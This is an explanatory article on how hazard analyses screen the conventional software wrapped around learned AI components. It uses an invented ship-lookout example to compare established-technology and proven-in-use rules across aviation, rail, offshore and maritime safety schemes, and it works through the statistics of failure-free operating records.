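# Risk screening of the conventional software in AI systems

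## What are the conventional parts of an AI system, and why screen them?

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, including their causes and severity. Engineers do these analyses for aircraft, ships, chemical plants and medical devices, and now also for systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). A full analysis takes a lot of expert time, so analysts often begin with screening, an early decision about which components or changes to analyse in detail and which to analyse less or not at all. One common reason to analyse a component less is that its technology is familiar and has a good record. Much of an AI system fits that description, because ordinary software reads the sensors for a model that has learned from data, interprets the model's output and acts on the result.

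### Hazards, severity and likelihood

In engineering, "hazard" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a leak of sensitive information. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, which the plant's engineers can control. Whether the release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which they can't control. "Brake failure" is only a possible cause of a hazard. For vehicles, the handbook lists the hazard of not keeping a safe distance from terrain and other obstacles, which applies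 equally well to a ship.

Severity measures how bad the outcome would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on the systems of large aircraft, has five classes of severity: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A minor condition might add slightly to the crew's workload, while a catastrophic one would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The FAA rates likelihood on a separate scale. It calls a condition "probable" if it expects the condition at least once in the life of each aeroplane of a type, and "extremely improbable" if it does not expect the condition in the combined life of all of them. Analysts rank risks by combining the two measures, often in a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other.

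Likelihood is the harder of the two to estimate. Leveson and Thomas cite a manufacturer of aircraft batteries that estimated a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Calculations of failure probability also assume that failures are random events, and Leveson and Thomas point out that software does not satisfy this assumption. A program does not wear out. If it contains a mistake, it will generally give the same wrong answer whenever the same inputs and internal state recur, so the chance of harm depends on how often they recur.

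### Parts that break and parts that work as specified

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended, whether it stops altogether or malfunctions. A cracked pipe is one example. An error is a wrong action by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. For example, if a programmer copies a formula wrongly, the error may remain in the code for years before an input exposes it.

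Traditional methods of hazard analysis look mainly for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, one of the oldest, analysts divide the system into components, ask how each could fail, and then combine the answers into a picture of the whole. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the components operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the system, there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the remaining interactions can be examined in pairs. They grant that these assumptions held, or came close enough, for the electromechanical systems of the past. They object to relying on them for systems full of software, where accidents can arise from interactions between components that have not failed and that meet all their requirements.

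One of their cases is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. The software had to shut the engines down at landing, which it detected through sensitive sensors in the legs. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The software treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected and the software followed its requirements. The gap in the requirements was an error in the FAA's vocabulary, and an analyst who went through the parts one by one, asking how each might break, could easily have missed it.

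An aircraft accident follows the same pattern. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft after touchdown. They are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until measurements indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) gives the test on the Airbus A320 as a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In the accident it describes, the landing did not meet those conditions at first, and the software, working as specified, prevented the pilots from overriding it. The reversers deployed nine seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft overran the runway, crashed and caught fire. A similar account by Leveson and Thomas mentions a very wet runway on which the wheels hydroplaned, sliding on a film of water without turning fast enough to meet the test.

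It is less certain how common such accidents are. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) says that losses in which every component works as designed are growing in number and importance, though it grants that component failures still cause many losses. Thomas makes much the same claim. Both works come from the group around STPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose method is meant to find this kind of cause, which is a reason for some caution. Others have raised the concern too. According to the FAA, an advisory working group doubted in 1998 whether techniques suited to conventional, non-complex systems adequately covered highly integrated ones. The FAA and manufacturers have since added methods to find errors in requirements and effects of integration.

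### Why analysts screen

No project has the staff to study every combination of components in the same depth. Seven components form 21 pairs and 200 components form 19,900, and those counts leave out interactions among three components and the people who operate them.

Trying would not necessarily be safer either. A long list of trivial findings can hide the few that matter, because reviewers have limited time and attention. For the first stage of an analysis, Leveson and Thomas advise teams with more than about seven to ten system-level hazards to consider grouping them, since too much detail makes a list hard to review and omissions harder to notice. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also puts a ranking step early in its outline of safety assessment. Engineers first identify the hazards, then evaluate their likelihood and consequences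 to prioritize safeguards. They only then write safety requirements, build the system, test it and monitor it in service.

Analysts can decide where to focus their effort based on severity. The FAA, for example, sets the depth of analysis separately for minor, major, and hazardous or catastrophic failure conditions. It also accepts an existing evaluation for a specific failure condition if the applicant can justify it, which avoids repeating work. Another basis is familiarity. An established-technology exemption is a rule that reduces the analysis of a component because its technology is well known and has a good record. Engineers have already found many of the faults in a familiar design, so analysts can spend the hours saved on unfamiliar ones. However, a component wrongly set aside at the start may never be examined again.

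### The learned core and its wrapper

The unfamiliar part of an AI system is usually its learned core, the part whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. A neural network is the usual example. To make one that recognises ships, developers collect images in which people have marked the ships, rather than writing rules for recognising them. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, often many millions of them, until its answers match the marks closely enough.

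Conventional software consists of explicit instructions, regardless of who wrote them. Code produced by a language model therefore counts, provided that the code itself contains no fitted parameters. According to the National Academies, a conventional component has a written specification of what it must do, whereas the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. Such a set is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built this way will never be perfect and that the rest of the design has to account for their errors.

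That task falls largely to the wrapper, the conventional software that feeds the learned core, interprets its output, limits it or acts on it. A wrapper has six jobs:

- Preparing inputs. Code reads a sensor or a file and converts the data to the size, units and order that the learned core had in training.
- Applying thresholds. Many learned cores produce a score, and code turns it into a yes or a no by comparing it with a fixed number.
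- Parsing outputs. The core produces rows of numbers or a string of text. Code extracts the fields that the rest of the program needs, e.g. the name of a command in a language model's reply.
- Keeping state over time. Some cores treat each input afresh, so code stores earlier results and relates the new ones to them.
- Carrying out actions. Code sends a command to a motor, a valve, a database or a screen. It may first check the command against a limit, and a conventional component that checks or limits the core's output in this way is a guard.
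- Handling faults. Code detects missing data, a late answer or a crash, and then retries, switches to a fallback or stops.

Developers choose where to draw the border between core and wrapper. In the architecture that the National Academies show for a self-driving vehicle, the perception subsystem contains eight computer vision components. Other modules combine the results of these components, and a planner chooses the path. For each of these, developers may use training or traditional methods, so a tracker can belong to the wrapper in one product and to the learned core in another.

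### A ship's lookout in two versions

An automated ship is one example. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has long used risk assessment in its rule-making. *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), a paper from IACS, the association of ship classification societies, reports that the United Kingdom proposed the method in 1993 and IMO approved guidelines for it in 2002. In May 2026, IMO adopted its first global code for autonomous ships (IMO, 2026). MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that the code applies to cargo ships from 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, and that IMO plans to bring a binding version into force in 2032. Under the code, a ship counts as autonomous if its technology can control actions without human intervention and is designed and verified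 to do so.

The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships* explains that the code adopts the existing collision regulations for these ships, including the duty to keep a lookout. The draft wording it quotes also requires the navigation system to "continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation".

The lookout described here and its numbers are invented. Its seven parts are easiest to understand by following how they handle one object, a cargo ship three nautical miles ahead on the opposite course.

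The camera driver collects ten images a second from a camera on the mast and reports a fault if an image does not arrive. The image-resizing code shrinks each image to a third of its width and height, to match the images the detector was trained on, so an approaching ship 30 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide. The object detector, a neural network, then processes the resized image and is the only learned part. For each object it finds, it produces a row of numbers giving the position and size of a box around the object, a code for the type of object, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Ideally these scores are calibrated, which means that nine in ten objects with a score of 0.9 are what the detector reports.

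The confidence threshold discards every row with a score below 0.6. The same code converts the remaining boxes from pixels into a bearing and an estimated distance. The tracker then links detections from successive images into a single moving object and estimates its course and speed. If a wave briefly hides the other ship, the tracker continues the track along its predicted path and deletes it after five seconds without a new detection.

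The alarm rule is a piece of geometry. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to the lookout's own ship, and **v** its relative velocity. If both ships hold their course and speed, the time until they are closest is

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them at that time is |**r** + **v**t|. At three nautical miles and a closing speed of 20 knots, t is nine minutes and the distance is zero. The rule raises an alarm whenever the predicted distance is under half a nautical mile and t lies between zero and 15 minutes, so it raises one here. The ship's navigation system, which lies outside the example, responds with a proposed turn. The last part, the limiter, cuts any course change above 30 degrees down to 30, and keeps the ship on its present course if the proposal is missing or unreadable.

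An older version of the lookout, which served for years on crewed ships, used a radar and a signal processor instead of a camera and a learned detector. The radar sent out pulses and timed their echoes, and the signal processor listed the bearing and distance of every echo above a set strength. The antenna turned 24 times a minute, so the tracker received 24 lists a minute, compared with 600 in the camera version. The tracker and the alarm rule were the same code as in the camera version. When the alarm sounded, an officer on the bridge decided whether to turn and by how much.

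| Part of the new lookout | Job | In the radar version |
|---|---|---|
| Camera driver | Preparing inputs, handling faults | Absent |
| Image resizing | Preparing inputs | Absent |
| Learned object detector | None: this is the learned core | Radar and its signal processor |
| Confidence threshold | Applying thresholds, parsing outputs | A set echo strength inside the signal processor |
| Tracker | Keeping state over time | Same code |
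| Alarm rule | Applying thresholds, carrying out actions | Same code |
| Limiter | Carrying out actions, handling faults | Absent: an officer chose the turn |

The developer of the new lookout must now plan its hazard analysis. The tracker and the alarm rule have been in service for years. The camera drivers and image resizing are everyday software, and the threshold and the limiter consist of a few comparisons and some arithmetic. If only the detector is new, can the analysts treat the other six parts as low-risk?

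## How do hazard analyses decide that a component is established technology?

Industries use different rules to decide whether a component is established technology, and those rules do not always give the same result for the same equipment. The radar version of the lookout is a fair test of them. It has no learned core and ships have carried it for years, so it should count as established technology if any equipment does.

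Suppose its manufacturer has two new customers. One wants the lookout for another cargo ship, with the same radar, similar ocean routes and an officer on the bridge. The other wants it for a passenger ferry that crosses a busy harbour. The manufacturer would use the same code for both. On the ferry, though, the alarm would sound all day, because vessels in a harbour constantly pass within its half-mile limit. The officer would probably start to ignore it or switch it off. The equipment is identical on both ships, so analysts will find this hazard only if they look at how people use it.

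### Aviation: three kinds of likeness

The FAA calls a system conventional if its function, the technology it uses, and the way people are meant to use it are all the same as, or closely similar to, those of approved systems in common use. A sensor is therefore not conventional if either its technology or its function is new. Similarity to an approved system that only a few aircraft carry does not help an applicant much, because the comparison has to be with systems in common use.

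"Complex" has a separate definition. A system is complex if people have difficulty understanding its operation, its failure modes or the effects of its failures without analytical methods. A large amount of code does not by itself make a system complex. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that can endanger an aircraft near the ground. Its software and interfaces may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the ability to predict windshear. The radar lookout is similar. Its tracker may contain intricate code, but if it fails, the crew on the bridge will see only a false alarm, a ship reported in the wrong place or no warning at all.

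A system can be conventional but complex, as a long-familiar type of autopilot may be, or simple but new. It must be both simple and conventional to qualify for the lightest treatment of dangerous failures.

The guidance describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to show that they comply with the regulation, and they may propose others. In outline, engineers first define the system, its interfaces and its functions. They then decide whether it is complex, conventional or similar to systems on other aircraft. Next they identify what could go wrong and how severe each outcome would be, usually through a functional hazard assessment, in which they take each function in turn and consider the effects of losing it or of having it work wrongly. Severity then largely determines how deep the rest of the analysis goes:

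- **No safety effect, or minor.** Engineers appraise the design and the installation to establish that the function is independent of others. An appraisal is a qualitative review, without failure rates.
- **Major.** The condition must have a probability of about one in 100,000 per flight hour or less. If the system resembles those on other aircraft in its relevant attributes, and its failure would have the same effects, an appraisal and a satisfactory service history are usually enough. Without that resemblance, a system that is not complex needs a qualitative assessment. A highly complex one without redundancy sometimes needs an analysis of its failure modes, supported by failure rates.
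- **Hazardous or catastrophic.** The limits are about one in ten million and one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers normally carry out a detailed analysis that combines qualitative and quantitative methods, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe.

The independence check applies even to functions that seem trivial. A reading light's failure is harmless on its own, but it might cause harm if the light shares a power supply with something important. If a system is too complex or too closely integrated with others for an appraisal to establish independence, the FAA expects more formal methods. It also warns that several conditions, each minor or major alone, can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

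One of the two ways to avoid the calculations for hazardous and catastrophic conditions applies to "very simple and conventional" installations. Experienced engineers may judge the condition unlikely enough by qualitative analysis alone, based on the degree of redundancy, the independence of the channels and the reliability record of the technology. Service experience with similar systems may be sufficient if those systems are commonly used on many aeroplanes and closely resemble the new one in both design and operating conditions.

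The other is for complex systems and is harder to use. The applicant must rigorously establish that the new system is similar to the older one in all relevant attributes, including the installation, and must show that the older system itself complies. According to the FAA, this typically requires access to all the design data of the older system. A manufacturer that reuses its own design may have those data, but a competitor that builds something similar probably does not.

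An applicant that relies on similarity between two systems for a major condition has to identify the differences between them and explain why the service history of one applies to the other. This requirement is probably the most useful safeguard in the scheme, because a reviewer can check the listed differences.

Familiarity also matters earlier, when engineers list the failure conditions. For a complex system, they have to work systematically through the effects of possible failures, singly and in combination. If the system is not complex and resembles others, they may derive the list from appraisals and from the service experience of those similar systems. The exemption therefore reduces the search for hazards as well as the work of showing that known hazards are unlikely. A hazard that never arose while the similar systems were in service could be missing from the list.

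None of this guidance applies to ships, but the same questions can be asked about the lookout. The lookout protects against an outside danger, as the fire protection in an aircraft's cargo compartment does. In limited cases where a single system provides such protection, the FAA expects any single failure that removes the protection to meet the standard for major conditions. Under that standard, the manufacturer could use similarity for the cargo ship by appraising the design and installation, listing differences such as antenna height, and explaining why the service record still applies.

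The important differences for the ferry are in the traffic, so the intended usage is no longer closely similar. The lookout is therefore not conventional there, even though the manufacturer has not changed it. The manufacturer would need at least a new qualitative assessment. That assessment ought to find the constant alarm, because the FAA tells applicants to assess unwanted operation of warnings, including nuisance alerts.

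### Rail: is the change significant?

Railway engineers in Europe screen changes rather than components. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) has applied since May 2015, and the United Kingdom kept an amended version after leaving the European Union. It covers technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway. The organisation that makes the change, which the regulation calls the proposer, first considers whether the change affects safety at all. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, based on six criteria:

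- Failure consequence: the credible worst case if the system fails, taking into account safety barriers outside it.
- Novelty: what is innovative in the railway sector, and also what is new to the organisation making the change.
- Complexity of the change.
- Monitoring: whether the organisation would be unable to monitor the change throughout the system's life and intervene.
- Reversibility: whether it would be unable to go back to the earlier system.
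- Additionality: whether the change is significant when considered together with recent safety-related changes to the same system that the organisation had judged not significant.

The novelty criterion also covers technology that is new only to the organisation adopting it. A signalling computer used across half of Europe is still new to a railway that has never operated one, and its staff have yet to learn how it fails. Additionality covers the gradual accumulation of small changes. In the lookout example, an owner might lower the antenna one year, reduce the night watch from two officers to one the next, and then connect a different display. The owner could reasonably call each change minor, but would have to judge the next one together with all those made since it last applied the full process.

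The article that lists the criteria gives them no weights or thresholds. If the proposer decides that the change is not significant, it may use its own safety method and only has to keep adequate documentation to justify the decision. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, strongly recommends using the full process anyway, although organisations may then omit parts such as independent assessment. Other British safety law still requires a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment for changes that are not significant.

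For a significant change, the proposer defines the system, including its boundary, interfaces, environment and the assumptions that limit the assessment. The proposer then identifies the hazards and uses one or more of three methods to show that each risk is acceptable.

The first is to apply a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls particular hazards when applied correctly. The code must be relevant to the hazards in question and either widely recognised in the railway sector or justified by the proposer to the assessor. The proposer need not analyse the risks from those hazards further, but must record the code's rules as safety requirements.

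Comparison with a reference system is the closest equivalent of aviation's similarity argument. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, have functions and interfaces similar to those of the new system, and operate under similar operational conditions in a similar environment. The proposer can then treat the risks that the reference system covers as acceptable, but must identify any deviations from that system.

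The remaining way is explicit risk estimation, which the European Commission describes as common for complex or innovative changes. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs no more than once in a billion operating hours. For an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours. These limits match those in aviation for catastrophic and hazardous conditions.

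Similar conditions are especially important for software, because inputs that expose a mistake may be rare in one place and common in another. The requirements are stricter when a proposer wants to reuse an existing safety assessment without having another assessor question it. The proposer must show that the system will operate under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, and that the earlier assessment used equivalent criteria for acceptable risk.

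Under these rules, the lookout would probably not count as a significant change on the cargo ship. The ferry is harder to predict. Its worst case is serious because it carries passengers, but the lookout is not new to shipping, the change is simple, and the crew can count the alarms and can always switch the lookout off and keep watch by eye. Experts might disagree about whether this change is significant.

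If the ferry operator decides that the change is significant, the cargo ships fail as a reference system because their operational conditions are different. If it decides that the change is not significant, it never has to consider the four conditions for a reference system, which are the part of the process most likely to expose the constant alarm. The independent assessor also reviews only the process for significant changes. The decision on significance does get some outside supervision, since railway companies must summarise these decisions in an annual safety report.

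### Offshore and energy: proven parts in a new arrangement

*Technology Qualification* (2013) is a recommended practice from DNV GL, a classification society now called DNV. Its first edition, in 2001, covered equipment for oil and gas exploration and production. Qualification here means gathering evidence that a technology will work as intended within acceptable limits of risk.

Until the end of 2012, the practice was titled *Qualification of New Technology* and covered new technologies whose failure could endanger life, property or the environment, or cost a lot of money. In July 2013, the title lost the word "new", and the scope became technologies "not covered by existing, validated requirements" that carried the same kinds of risk. New technologies often lack such requirements, but an existing standard may cover a recent product, and a technology that is decades old may have no validated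 requirements for a particular job.

According to a guidance note, a system made of qualified or proven components may still need qualification as a whole if engineers assemble them in a different way. Proven technology may also need qualification when its environment changes. The practice does not exclude software, and an appendix to the 2013 edition outlines a process for qualifying it.

In the lookout, reliable components could fail when combined in a new way. Its radar sends the tracker a new list of echoes every 2.5 seconds, and the tracker deletes any track that goes five seconds without an update. Suppose the cargo ship's owner instead connects the tracker to a reliable radar they already have from another manufacturer, which turns ten times a minute. A new list now arrives every six seconds, so the tracker deletes every track before it can update it. Neither component is faulty, and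 both have excellent records. A simple test would reveal this mismatch, but a small difference in how the two radars record the time of an echo might go unnoticed until two ships were close together.

If existing, validated requirements cover the cargo ship's lookout with its original radar, the practice would not apply to it. Using the lookout on the ferry would change its environment, which is a reason to consider qualification despite its record at sea. The note says only that such a system "may" need qualification, so someone still has to decide whether the harbour is different enough to require it.

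Once a technology enters the process, qualifying it takes more work than comparing it with an older system. DNV (2019) says the current edition aims for a traceable path from a technology's functions and targets, through its relevant failure modes, to the qualification activities and the evidence. If the ferry's operator followed this path, it would have to state what the alarm is for. If the stated function were, for example, "alert the officer to vessels that need action", an alarm that sounds for nearly every passing vessel would clearly not perform it.

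### Ships: only what differs from a conventional ship

*Risk analysis procedure for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships) was written for ships rather than adapted from another industry. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association produced it with Japan's National Maritime Research Institute as part of the safety assessment for MEGURI2040, a Japanese autonomous ship project. The procedure covers ships on which a computer supports the crew's decisions and ships on which the final decision-maker is sometimes not a sailor.

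The procedure starts from the Japan Ship Technology Research Association's premise that ships designed, built and operated in the conventional way are sufficiently safe, so "further risk analysis of the ship itself is unnecessary". Analysts examine only the parts and operations that differ. The association gives no figures to support this premise, and conventional ships do collide and run aground. The premise is better understood as a decision to examine the risks that automation adds and leave the rest to the existing rules for ships. Because it also covers how people operate the ship, a radar remains conventional only as long as the crew use it in a conventional way.

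Two further steps bring some familiar equipment back into the analysis. First, the team's list of what is different about the ship must include new uses of existing equipment as well as new equipment. Second, the team models the new system as a set of hardware and software elements, with the inputs and outputs that pass between them. If any element interacts with existing equipment on the ship, the team adds that equipment to the model and analyses how the new system affects it.

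Faults in old equipment can also affect new equipment. The procedure covers much of this in its topics for the first analysis, which include defects in the sensors and control equipment linked to the automation. Its examples of hazards include the loss of a sensor's signal, sensor data that gradually becomes less reliable, and replacement equipment that is incompatible with the automation. They also include mismatches at interfaces, such as two systems that cover different ranges or use different models of how the ship moves. Most of the equipment in these examples could be ordinary.

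The team also records the conditions in which the automation can work properly, known as its operational design domain. In the worked example of a 45-metre ferry, these include wind of up to 7 metres per second, visibility of at least 500 metres and no more than eight ships within three nautical miles. The list makes "intended usage" more precise, because anyone can check whether conditions on a new route stay within these limits.

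Experts then discuss the hazards in a workshop and score each accident scenario for frequency and severity. Risk is the product of the two, R = F × S, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log R = log F + log S

The association's example scales use whole numbers for these logarithms, with a constant added to keep the scores positive. An event expected once a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships scores 3 for frequency. Minor injuries score 1 for severity, and multiple deaths score 4. Adding the frequency and severity scores gives a risk index of 4 for minor injuries and 7 for multiple deaths, a difference of three, which means the risk is a thousand times greater for multiple deaths.

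This procedure requires no analysis of the radar lookout on the crewed cargo ship. It requires none for the one on the crewed ferry either, because an officer who uses a radar alarm is part of conventional shipping. The procedure would therefore miss the constant alarm, although "too many alarms" is on the association's list of hazards for automated ships. The procedure is meant for automation, so this is not really a failing, but it shows how much depends on the assumption that conventional arrangements are safe.

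The result changes if the owner connects the alarm to an automatic steering system, even a simple one made entirely of conventional software. The team analyses the steering system because it is new, and includes the radar, the tracker and the alarm rule in the model because they interact with it. The alarm rule also has a new use. It used to alert an officer to another ship, and the officer could look out of the window and dismiss a false alarm. Now the same output turns the ship, perhaps into the path of a third vessel. An error that used to be a nuisance could now cause a collision, even though the code is the same.

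### What the four schemes have in common

| Scheme | Technology | Function | Use | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (FAA) | Same as, or close to, that of approved systems in common use | Same or closely similar | Same or closely similar intended usage; close operating conditions for the most severe failures | Independence from other functions, even for minor failures |
| Rail (European Commission) | New to the sector or to the organisation? | Similar to that of the reference system | Similar operational and environmental conditions to the reference system | Similar interfaces to the reference system |
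| Offshore and energy (DNV GL) | Covered by existing, validated requirements? | Defined at the start of qualification | A changed environment may require qualification | A different assembly of proven parts may require qualification as a whole |
| Ships (Japan Ship Technology Research Association) | Different from that of a conventional ship? | New features are analysed | New uses of existing equipment are analysed | Existing equipment that interacts with the new system joins the analysis |

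None of these schemes grants an exemption for familiar technology alone. Each also has some test of how people will use the equipment and what it connects to. This additional test is especially important for software, because a developer can copy a program exactly, and the copy will pass any test of the technology even if everything around it has changed.

The schemes differ mainly in when these tests apply. In aviation, the definition of "conventional" includes intended usage, so an applicant cannot claim the label without considering it. In rail, the detailed comparison of functions, interfaces and conditions comes only after someone has judged the change significant. The Japanese procedure applies a strong test of connections only to equipment that interacts with something new. An analyst who borrows one of these rules for another industry therefore needs to adopt the whole sequence of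 tests, because a phrase such as "proven technology" means little without them.

Engineers have to judge how close "similar" has to be, because there is no measurement for it. The traffic on two ocean routes is never identical, for example, and the difference begins to matter at some point between an empty ocean and a crowded harbour. The person who judges may also have an interest in the answer. In aviation, the applicant has to convince the regulator, which makes the finding of compliance. In rail, the organisation that wants the change decides whether it is significant and also chooses how to show that the risk is acceptable. The Japanese procedure relies on a workshop that may include owners, designers, navigators and safety specialists, so it at least brings in several points of view.

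### The case for lighter treatment

Despite these weaknesses, there are good reasons to have such rules, most obviously to keep effort proportionate. The European Commission cites the principle of proportionality when it allows a reduced process for changes that follow a widely recognised code of practice. If hundreds of railways have controlled a hazard by following the same code, another team is unlikely to learn much by working out the risk from scratch.

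Accumulated experience may also be better evidence than a fresh calculation. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failure rates are usually too imprecise to give accurate probabilities. It also considers it impractical to analyze every piece of a modern microcircuit-based unit, and suggests that engineers compensate partly by using lessons from similar technology. Data on new equipment can be even worse. The Japan Ship Technology Research Association notes that teams often have no usable data for a hazard and have to score it from expert experience. A detailed analysis of a new component may therefore involve more guesswork than a short analysis of an established one.

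Experience can also count against a component. Under the aviation guidance, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. The rule does more than save time, because engineers who rely on service history must also accept its evidence of failures.

Similarity arguments are strongest when the new use resembles the old one. The radar lookout's record at sea is good evidence about the radar's motor, which turns in much the same way in a harbour, but weak evidence of whether an officer will tolerate the alarm there. A sensible similarity argument might therefore accept one part of the record and reject another, instead of treating the whole lookout as established or new.

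Rules can also allow for a component that has no relevant record yet. The FAA lets applicants build extra caution into the analysis or the design when they lack adequate data to validate their assumptions, as with a novel system. They can later relax some of the precautions based on data collected in service, for example by extending the interval between checks. The ferry's operator could put a second officer on watch during the first months and record how often the alarm sounds and how often anyone needs it.

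## How much safety does a record of past use show?

The tracker in the lookout has run on crewed ships for years. If nobody has recorded a failure, its manufacturer may want to call it proven in use, meaning that its operating record, rather than how its programmers developed it, shows that it is reliable enough. This claim is stronger the longer the record is and the more closely the new job matches the old one. The effect of length is easy to calculate, and for the most severe hazards almost no record is long enough to support the claim.

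### The rules for a proven-in-use claim

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of operation and SIL 4 less than one per 100 million. Developers normally qualify for a level by following the methods the standard sets for it. Sometimes engineers want to use a familiar instrument that nobody has assessed this way. They then have to rely on its past use, according to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023).

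Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reproduces a summary of the conditions for relying on past use from an earlier edition of the standard. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close". If they differ at all, the applicant must show by analysis and testing that undiscovered faults are unlikely enough for the SIL in question. The applicant also needs adequate failure data and must weigh them against the component's complexity, the novelty of its design and the consequences if it fails. The applicant must still meet the separate rules on random hardware faults and on how the system behaves when it detects a fault.

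The 2010 edition offered three routes for reusing existing software, but for the proven-in-use route it referred readers to requirements in a part of the standard that excludes software. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a technical specification, provides requirements written for software and restricts them to SIL 1 and SIL 2. It also warns that hidden internal states can change how a program runs even when the recorded conditions are identical. The SIL restriction may not exclude many real claims. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post on a system safety mailing list, reports that most people in the discussion thought it implausible that companies would have enough good data even for SIL 2.

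ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, accepts the same kind of argument at 70% confidence, where IEC 61508 requires 95%. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, compares how many failure-free hours are needed to support a failure rate of one in ten million per hour. A car maker needs 12 million hours under ISO 26262, compared with 30 million under IEC 61508.

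ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety controls of machinery, is stricter about anything that runs software. A component can count as "well-tried" if engineers have used it widely and successfully in similar applications, but a note in the 2015 edition excludes complex electronics such as microprocessors and programmable controllers. The computer that reads a switch on a machine guard therefore does not qualify, no matter how many factories use it, although the switch itself may if it is a simple one.

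### From failure-free hours to a failure rate

The hours in these standards come from a short calculation. Suppose that a component fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. Divide a period of t hours into n short intervals. The chance of a failure in any one interval is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is about

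(1 − λt/n)ⁿ

which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. A component that fails once in 100,000 hours on average therefore has a 37% chance of running for 100,000 hours without failing, and a clean record of that length is weak evidence that it does any better.

To get a bound from a clean record, find the failure rate at which such a record would be quite surprising. For 95% confidence, "surprising" means a chance of 5%:

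e^(−λt) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/t ≈ 3/t

If a component has run for t hours without failing, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/t failures per hour. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such components would have run that long without failing. To claim a given average time between failures with the same confidence, the engineer needs a failure-free record about three times as long as that average.

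| Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 units running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The multiplier is 4.6 for 99% confidence and 1.2 for the 70% confidence level used in ISO 26262. A single failure in the record raises the multiplier for 95% confidence from 3 to about 4.7.

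People also disagree about which row applies. SIL 2 covers failure rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. Analog Devices uses the stricter end of that range, as the table in IEC 61508 does, and calculates that 30 million hours are needed. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, uses the more lenient end and calculates 3 million. A manufacturer with 5 million failure-free hours would therefore meet Ladkin's requirement but not the stricter one.

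If 50 ships carry the lookout's tracker and each spends 6,000 hours a year at sea, one year without a failure gives 300,000 hours, enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The same fleet would need 100 years without a failure to support a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the aviation limit for hazardous conditions.

Aviation's limit for catastrophic conditions, 10⁻⁹ per flying hour, is harder still to demonstrate, but there is a good reason for it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would have about a one in ten chance of any such failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the limit is reasonable for each one. But the fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in that time, so even a record with no failures would support a rate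 of only 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 30 times the limit.

Testing before service does not supply the evidence of safety that a record of past use lacks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Fault-tolerant systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

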